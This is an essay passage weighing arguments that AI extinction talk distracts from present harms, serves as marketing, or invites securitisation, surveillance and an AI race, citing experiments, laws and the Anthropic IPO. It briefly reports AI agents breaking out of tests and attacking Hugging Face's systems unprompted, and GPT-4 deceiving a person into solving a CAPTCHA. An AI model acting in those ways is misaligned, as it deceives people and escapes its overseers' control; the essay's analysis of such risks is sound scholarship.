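*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics would have to show both that extinction talk causes the effects they blame on it, such as hype and investment, and that those effects reduce efforts against present harms. The first step is doubtful because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the worry. The paper is more favourable to the critics on the second step, finding distraction plausible when speakers discuss only systems that don't yet exist and play down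 the harms of those that do. The criticism therefore fits the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book better than the 2023 extinction statement, whose organisers said it was crucial to address present harms as well.

Some of the harm that critics treated as speculative has also since been documented. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls and treated machines "going rogue" as fantasy. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticised the pause letter. The break-in was a present harm of the kind that people worried about loss of control had predicted, though it was nowhere near extinction. The 2023 reply to the pause letter insisted on accountability, which fits this case because OpenAI chose to run the test that led to the break-in and was responsible for containing it.

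### What five headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main experimental test of the hypothesis. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out favourable results afterwards.

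Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers based the headlines on real ones but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

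Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third.

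The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading none. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions across the three experiments. With that many tests, a few low P values will occur by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards. Researchers usually call an effect real only if the P value is below 0.05.

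| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
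| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

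The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of that risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Most rose slightly, though only the rise in the first experiment is statistically convincing. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that people who become wary of AI for one reason become readier to believe the others, which would explain that rise.

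The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, which is close to what the critics fear. The third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely, at least among Americans. However, the third experiment included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in the second rated only one from each category.

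Participants also rated present harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two about equally for impact, which is surprising, since literal extinction would have the greater impact. The paper's title claims slightly more than its results support, since Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the text only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. But each of their three experiments had a good chance of detecting a substantial effect on individual readers, and they found none that held across experiments.

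However, a participant can rate every danger highly, while an editor has limited space on the front page and must choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

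Reading five headlines in one afternoon is also very different from following three years of news. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of coverage, but the rise and fall of extinction talk gives a rough test of longer exposure. Governments spoke much less about catastrophe from early 2025 until the summer of 2026. If extinction talk had been crowding out concern about bias, that concern should have recovered, but it declined. The Biden order that Trump revoked had also told federal agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms, and Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias when it changed its name. Political changes probably explain both decisions. Even so, campaigners against biased algorithms in 2025 had lost far more to governments that disliked regulation than to people who feared extinction.

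The critics have a better case when they argue that extinction talk takes up space in the news. A technology reporter who spends Tuesday on Jacob Coxon's resignation can't spend it on a wrongful arrest, even if readers would have worried about both. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. According to the 2026 review, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI leave a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball was dismayed that so little of the enormous coverage of Coxon examined where his claims came from.

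This evidence shows that extinction got a lot of coverage, but not what editors would have run otherwise. Without the extinction story, the wrongful arrest might still have lost its place to a story about a new phone. The executives who warn about extinction also make headlines about present or near-term harms. By April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, talk of doom had gone out of fashion among them, and they were warning about jobs and cybersecurity instead. Amodei has probably done more than most of his critics to put job losses in the news, by predicting that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

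There is less evidence on funding. Money for present harms has grown since 2023, though it might have grown more without competition from extinction research. Ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million in the week of the Bletchley summit to protect rights, democracy and workers, and in 2025 a coalition called Humanity AI pledged $500 million over five years for similar work. Much of the private funding for extinction research comes from donors who took up the subject because they care about catastrophes, and who would more likely have spent the money on pandemics than on biased hiring software. Public money is easier to divert. The British government, for example, could have given the money behind its AI institute to the regulators who deal with discrimination and fraud. A proper test would follow the same funders from 2022 onwards and see whether they moved grants from one subject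 to the other.

Hanna and Bender have a different complaint about money. They say too much AI research comes from companies or from academics the industry pays. That would be a problem even without any talk of extinction.

Legislation provides clearer evidence, and it does not support the distraction hypothesis. The negotiators who wrote systemic-risk duties into the EU's AI Act also required some organisations to assess how their AI systems would affect fundamental rights, and kept strict rules for AI used in hiring and credit. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. California's Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several against deepfakes, in the month he vetoed SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other. Congress has passed no law on catastrophic risk from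 AI, but in 2025 it criminalised publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

A list of laws leaves out any bill that nobody had time to write. ControlAI's 45-minute meetings with British politicians took time that another campaign might have had, though there is no evidence that the other campaign would have been about AI. The White House accord of 2026 is the critics' best recent example, because presidential attention is very scarce and Trump gave some of it to what he calls super intelligence. Even so, it is hard to believe that he would otherwise have given that time to a present harm such as housing discrimination.

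### Extinction as a sales pitch

The critics also think that the narrative makes the companies that repeat it look good. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender as saying that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A warning that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) concludes that such a product "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

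In 2019 OpenAI said its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, then released it. The main result was greater curiosity about OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses the much-repeated story of how GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA for it. OpenAI's account, published with the model, left out the prompts and help that humans had given, which made the model look more cunning than it was. OpenAI may not have intended this.

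The charge became sharper in 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within two weeks in June both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for a stock-market listing. In September Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that the companies also use the danger as an excuse to carry on, on the grounds that if AI might kill everyone, conscientious people should build it before unscrupulous people do.

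Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospectus is weak evidence that such warnings are salesmanship, because the law requires companies to disclose risks. Leaving out a danger that the chief executive discusses on television would invite lawsuits. The founders' letter in the same filing is closer to a pitch, since the founders tell investors that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

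Some of the professionals who commented thought the warnings should hurt sales of Anthropic's shares rather than help them. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that misbehaving models cast doubt on whether the company could keep growing. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the company's value at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees, compared with the $2 trillion people had talked of in early October. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17 per cent up on the first day.

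A believer in criti-hype can point to the record, and a sceptic can point to the missing half a trillion. Neither proves much, because there is no identical company that listed its shares without mentioning extinction to compare with. Anthropic had also just reported quarterly revenue of nearly $17 billion, up 47 per cent from the previous quarter, which would attract investors even without talk of extinction.

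The usual reply to the charge that these warnings are a sales pitch is that some of the people giving them lost money by it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, as he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He isn't wholly disinterested, because he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He also said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. But his decision to give up his Anthropic shares and accuse both companies of gambling with people's lives is hard to reconcile with a sales motive.

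The companies have also made some commercial sacrifices. OpenAI held back a new model in September after poor results in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company would not go public while safety risks were mounting. Sean O'Kane, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, thought the summer's break-ins looked like companies losing track of their models, not polished publicity. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on the discussion at TechCrunch, also reports that his colleague Kirsten Korosec suspected the companies were showing off without quite meaning to.

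The best versions of the charge don't accuse anybody of lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Serazio says that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. A company can profit from a warning that may still be true, so the sensible response is to have people outside the companies check it, with access to the models. Gebru and her co-authors asked for something similar in 2023, when they wanted the law to make companies document their models and training data. Amodei told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people can already verify some of what he says, while the rest depends on the future. On the day of Anthropic's listing, he promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record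 IPO*. Shareholders will test that promise.

Resignations do less to answer Ball's complaint that the industry decides what the public debate is about even when its members attack one another. Reporters assumed that the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is, so a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic got more attention than the moderators and gig workers Gebru and her colleagues had wanted heard. Ball writes that when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, observed that there was no calculation behind the figure that anyone could check. The presenter could have asked Hinton how he arrived at it.

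## The view that the narrative endangers liberty and security

Some critics, many of them scholars of law or international relations, fear what governments might do if they took warnings of extinction seriously. States that thought their survival was at stake have spied on their citizens, suspended rights and raced their rivals to build weapons. Critics who call extinction talk a distraction have a different fear, that governments will neglect ordinary harms.

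### How an issue leaves normal politics

These critics take their main concept, securitisation, from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the idea by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill many more people each year, but people accept them as a part of life, while governments have used terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

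Securitisation begins when a speaker whom people are inclined to believe, usually a minister or some other member of an elite, declares a threat to something people value, such as a state, an economy or a religious community. The speaker claims that it will not survive unless somebody acts at once, and that normal procedures are too slow, so the government needs exceptional measures such as emergency powers, secrecy or force. An audience, which may be the public, a legislature or a handful of generals, then accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

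Scholars can use this account without deciding whether the threat is real. Some of its critics even think climate change is dire enough to deserve securitisation, much as MIRI thinks about AI. The account can be difficult to apply in practice because it is often unclear which audience matters and when it has been persuaded, as Stritzel (2007) complained in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*. Floyd adds in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* that leaders of liberal democracies do not always resort to exceptional measures when responding to a threat.

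The debate about AI in 2023 illustrates both points. The signatories of the extinction statement had authority, named a threat to survival and compared it to nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, an important member of their audience, quoted them, told people not to lose sleep over it and funded a small institute. The European Union and California later passed laws that opponents could fight in the legislature and can still challenge in court. By the 1998 definition of securitisation, the extinction statement was a securitising move that mostly failed, because governments that accepted part of the warning kept to normal politics.

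### Humanity or the nation

Speakers who call AI a threat to survival may be asking their audience to protect all of humanity or only one nation, and the two appeals lead to very different measures.

| Step | Appeal for humanity | Appeal for one nation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Scientists, campaigners, some company heads | Officials, defence advisers, some company heads |
| Threat | AI that nobody controls | A rival that gets powerful AI first |
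| What needs protecting | The human species | The state and its lead over rivals |
| Audience | The great powers together | One government and its legislature |
| Exceptional measures | A worldwide halt, with inspections | A crash programme, secrecy, sabotage |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found appeals to both humanity and the nation in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. Most of the technical experts spoke for humanity. Government bodies mostly spoke for the nation, but they differed in emphasis. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, regulation accounted for 20 per cent of the codes and military matters for under 2 per cent. In a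 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3 per cent and military matters for 11 per cent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The contrast shows that official language depends heavily on which body is writing, since a security commission would be expected to discuss armies.

Guo and Zhang used the same theory in their comparison of European, American and Chinese texts, which included the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. To find the words most closely tied to "safety", they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

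NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of fifteen-word stretches of text that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they only ever appear together. In the European texts, "health" scored 0.52 with "safety". In the Chinese texts, "stability" scored 0.24 with *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

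A second measure, eigenvector centrality, ranks a word highly if it is linked to other highly ranked words. Guo and Zhang treat the top words as a guide to how each government exercises control. In Europe the top term was "conformity assessment", the check that a product must pass before sale. In the United States the top words were "education", "employment" and "finance", and in China they concerned AI-generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that Europe governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as a flow of information to keep orderly. They think this makes international coordination very hard even when everyone wants it.

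The American result is weakly supported because it seems to rest on a single mention of "robustness", the word most closely tied to "safety" in the American texts. "Robustness" appears in exactly fifteen of the fifteen-word stretches, which is the count a single mention would produce because the stretches overlap. "Health", by comparison, appears in 975 of the European stretches. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts describe how governments intend to govern, and that enforcement may differ.

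China's rules restrict liberty by requiring companies to register some AI services with the state and label what those services generate. But the official reason is social stability, which the Communist Party was invoking long before superintelligence became a concern there.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why appeals for humanity so often lose to appeals for the nation. In *Existential Security* (2020), he argued that security policy should protect humankind, and that treating threats to everyone as matters of national security could make them worse. His dissertation, summarised in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so appeals for humanity depend on agreement among the great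 powers and fail when leaders fear a rival more than the technology. Whether the powers agree depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders personally believe about the threat.

Sears died in March 2023, days before the pause letter, so he never tested his theory on the campaign that followed. Events since then fit the theory fairly well. President Trump objected that slowing down would give China the lead, which is the kind of fear Sears described. The talks that Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed to are a modest exception.

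Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to securitise nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity has succeeded, yet countries have signed treaties on both. States sometimes act out of national self-interest instead. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons partly to stop adversaries from acquiring similar ones, and that negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention came afterwards. However, the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing.

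### Surveillance and emergency powers

If a single mistake could end everything, almost any precaution can look reasonable. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) takes this reasoning further than most. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a method that lets anyone make a virus capable of killing billions. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball.

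Bostrom argues that, among billions of people, a few would use such a method. In his view, police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and governments cannot reliably solve the worst problems of international cooperation. General protection against black balls would require closing both gaps, through extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance. According to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, Bostrom has described one possible form of this policing, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras, and AI would monitor the footage.

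Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". His claim is conditional, so the case for surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacks the plan as a supposed cure for every danger, but a reader replied that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance. Those dangers are serious on his own terms, because a world government that used the tags to make itself permanent could be an existential catastrophe by the definition he gave in 2002.

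Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, base their objection on the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is something specific, like an army on the border, and emergency measures can end when it goes away. A risk is a condition that might produce harm one day, so a government that takes emergency measures against risks has no obvious point at which to stop and no obvious limit on whom the measures affect. They also ask who gets to speak for humanity, and suspect that a security elite in powerful countries would do so in its own interest.

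Policing a rare danger would intrude on the liberty of many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a country of 60 million people contains 60 who would build a deadly virus, and an AI monitor correctly classifies 99 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent. It would catch about 59 of the plotters and flag about 600,000 innocent people, so officers would have to investigate about 10,000 people for each real plotter. Critics worry that a government might still think this worthwhile if one plotter could kill a billion people.

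This argument rests mostly on prediction. Hobson and Corry cite no government that has introduced such surveillance because of AI. The nearest real cases are proposals for emergency shutdown powers, such as Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain. There is some evidence of governments taking shortcuts. New Humanist notes that neither AISI nor its American counterpart was created by legislation, and that critics could not tell why the institutes had chosen to study some risks and not others. The institutes' findings were only recommendations, which limits the harm. New Humanist rates the EU's AI Act much higher for consent, clear rules and proportionality, but says it should have had an expiry date to force lawmakers to reconsider it.

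Defenders of the narrative reply that countries have controlled dangerous technologies for decades under ordinary law. Regulators license nuclear power stations, aircraft and medicines, and inspectors visit chemical plants under a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells agree that many proposals for AI need no securitisation. They compare the reporting that Biden's order required for the largest training runs to normal practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. But they think that registering and controlling every system above a certain capability would probably require securitisation first.

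Laws passed through the ordinary legislative process can also restrict liberty. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress debated and passed in 1946, made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen working alone. It restricted what people could publish for decades.

### Who controls the models

Non-proliferation limits who can obtain dangerous AI models, chips or knowledge, which gives power to whoever is allowed to keep them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a detailed version. Governments would track advanced chips, for instance by having the chips report their location. Companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as closely as states guard sensitive information, and would detect and block malicious users. The aim is to keep weapons from terrorists and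 small hostile states.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose laws that would allow only a few companies to hold powerful models. Everybody else would depend on those companies, and one flaw could affect every hospital and bank that uses the same model. Enforcement is also likely to become more intrusive over time, because more people can train a given model as computing gets cheaper, and officials would have to watch more people.

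Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are concerned with who decides how much danger the public should bear. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped to found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. But he thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organisations now do both.

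The companies' record supports these critics. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to drop its promise to pause or to keep its Mythos model from general release. No regulator or court made the decision about Mythos, though it may have been right.

Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they say that AI safety advocates use existential risk and the race with China to rush AI into the armed forces. That may describe companies that warn of catastrophe and sell to the military, but MIRI and PauseAI want development to stop. The history in their study also counts against their argument, because Americans set safety limits for nuclear power through elected representatives and regulators during the Cold War, so fear of annihilation did not make democratic decisions impossible.

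The narrative may also have contributed little to the present concentration of power. Few companies could afford to train the best models even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The laws that followed the warnings of 2023 mostly place extra duties on the largest developers and spare smaller ones. The Sanders and Casar bill would move power to a new federal department. Non-proliferation would do more to entrench today's leading companies, but it remains largely a proposal except for chips.

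### Racing to survive

A government warned that superintelligence could destroy everyone also learns how powerful it would be. An official who doubts that AI would escape human control may disregard the danger but remember how powerful the technology would be. In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that even talking about an AI race could do harm before any race began, by discouraging cooperation and making it harder to spend time on safety. They also feared that developers in a real race would cut corners, and they feared the power that the winner would hold.

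Some officials have reached the conclusion that critics of the narrative feared. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a commission advising the US Congress on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks).

*Superintelligence Strategy* is the most developed version of the national-security framing. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote it, leads the centre that organised the extinction statement. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses cannot stop states from competing. A state that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every state, or keep control and perhaps dominate all the others. Both prospects give rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, first by secretly corrupting its training and, as a last resort, by bombing its data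 centres. They argue that the threat of sabotage would deter each government from a bid for dominance.

They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, reveal more about their data centres and build these far from cities. They combine it with non-proliferation and what they call competitiveness, which includes adopting AI weapons and making advanced chips at home in case of a conflict over Taiwan.

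They think the arrangement already exists, but much of their evidence comes from nuclear history. For example, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. They also say that defining the thresholds for escalation and monitoring rival projects are problems with no tidy solution. A state that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance might attack it. Under this plan, the fear of extinction that was supposed to unite governments would give them a reason to prepare attacks on one another.

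There is more observed evidence that talk of a race weakens safety law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls trading safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters argued was needed to avoid losing to China. The ban never became law. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

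Abiri argues that giving up rules on AI to stay ahead makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down a great deal, and speed makes the country safer. He doubts all three. The gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country might permanently give up its rules for a lead that mostly disappears in little more than a year. The main counter-argument is that a short lead could become permanent if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Past leads cannot settle whether that would happen, but Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility seriously, which is why they fear a bid for dominance.

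Abiri's evidence also counts against blaming the existential-risk narrative for the race. The politicians who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI generally dismiss talk of extinction, while Abiri himself cites the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to regulate it. The United States first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Companies also race because the one with the best model wins customers and investors. Anthropic's new policy on pausing refers to its lead over competitors, which are other companies as well as foreign states.

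Company founders are the best evidence that fear of AI can start a race to build it. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. New Humanist reports that in 2016 Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and warned that it could create a dictatorship, yet he now says people can trust his own company to build superintelligence. Anthropic's founders also say they started the company partly to avoid AI's dangers. These founders may also have wanted money and fame, but each believed AI was very dangerous and responded by starting another company to build it.

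### Liberty under an uncontrolled AI

People who fear losing control of AI think their critics overlook the largest threat to liberty. Someone living under a harsh emergency law can hope that a court ruling, an election or a revolt will end it. If humanity permanently lost control of its future to machines, none of these would help. A government that kept control of such machines could be nearly as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

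Both this reply and the fear of a global surveillance state depend on predictions. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can break out of tests and attack computers without being instructed to, but not that they could hold power over a country. Anyone comparing the two dangers has to guess how likely each is and how long it would last. Pointing out that extinction would be worse is not enough to justify a severe restriction.

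Past attacks provide firmer support for taking precautions. Less than seven weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's powers of surveillance. An AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people could lead to a similar expansion. Preventing one would protect liberty as well as lives, which gives governments a reason to act even if they do not believe that AI could cause human extinction.

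The same history is a reason to write emergency powers before an emergency, when legislators have time to limit them. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after thirty days unless ministers make new ones, and within a week of going before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Lawmakers could put the same limits on a minister's power to shut down an AI system.

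## Whether fear of extinction leads people to act or to give up

Critics of the existential-risk narrative who worry about emergency powers assume that frightened citizens will demand action. Others expect them to do nothing, because a danger that could kill everyone seems too big for one person to affect. For about seventy years, psychologists have debated whether fear leads people to act or to give up, mostly by studying warnings about smoking, driving and disease.

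### Fear with and without a remedy

Kim Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message without considering the remedy. If it seems serious, they become frightened and ask whether the remedy works and whether they could carry it out. They act against the danger if they believe both. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

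Training material from The Communication Initiative gives the example of an advert that shows the harm from smoking but offers no advice. The advert will probably work on non-smokers, who already know how to stay safe, and fail with smokers, because a smoker who has tried to quit several times learns from it only that they are in trouble.

Under the model, warnings about extinction seem unlikely to move people to act. A smoker can lower their own risk by quitting, but nobody can lower their own risk of extinction by acting alone. For a voter who hears that AI may kill everyone to see a point in writing a letter, they have to believe that a treaty would work, that governments might sign it, and that one more letter would make a difference. A voter who is sure that a treaty would work may still not write if they doubt either of the other two.

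The largest test of these ideas, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a more frightening message than the other. On average, the more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. That put the typical person who saw it closer to the recommendation than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

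Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they told the audience that the remedy works or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when they did neither. So fear helped a little even without that reassurance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. This counts against the strongest version of the worry that fear leads people to give up.

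They also found that extremely frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed a fair comparison. Messages that stressed both how bad the harm would be and the audience's own risk changed behaviour, while those that stressed only the harm had no clear effect. Frightening messages worked better when they asked for a single act, such as getting a vaccination, than for a lasting habit, such as exercise. ControlAI's tools for messaging a lawmaker ask for a single act, while campaigning for a treaty over several years is more like a lasting habit.

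MIRI wants legislators to understand that their own children would die, and a small 1965 experiment by Powell suggests why that might matter. It compared threats to the listener, his family and the nation. When the threat was to the family, the more frightening version of the message shifted attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations in the intended direction. It had almost no effect when the threat was to the nation, and when the threat was to the listener himself, it shifted attitudes by half a standard deviation in the opposite direction. Each comparison involved fewer than thirty men, so chance could account for much of this.

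Four-fifths of the samples were about health. Only 13 were about the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.45. The comparison between messages with and without a remedy is also less reliable than it looks, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, avoided that problem by including only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did. In the six that qualified, the threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think the remedy would work. The two groups of researchers agree that a remedy helps, but disagree about whether fear without one does a little good or none. These six experiments are more relevant to campaigners who want people to act and not merely agree, but there are very few of them.

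Few studies in this field measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, the frightening version of the message made no difference to whether they did.

### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, by contrast, predicts that talk of extinction makes people defensive however good the remedy is. It holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to the values of their own culture. In a 1994 American experiment, participants who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred someone who had written a pro-American essay to someone who had written an anti-American one.

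If that result were reliable, it would be a problem for anyone seeking a treaty, because an American who read that AI might kill everyone could become more patriotic and more eager to beat China to superintelligence.

The finding that thinking about death makes people defend their worldview more strongly doesn't seem to be reliable. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat one of the experiments behind it in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. Half the laboratories worked from the published article without expert help, and the other half followed a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped to design. Neither half found the effect. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, and the confidence interval included zero.

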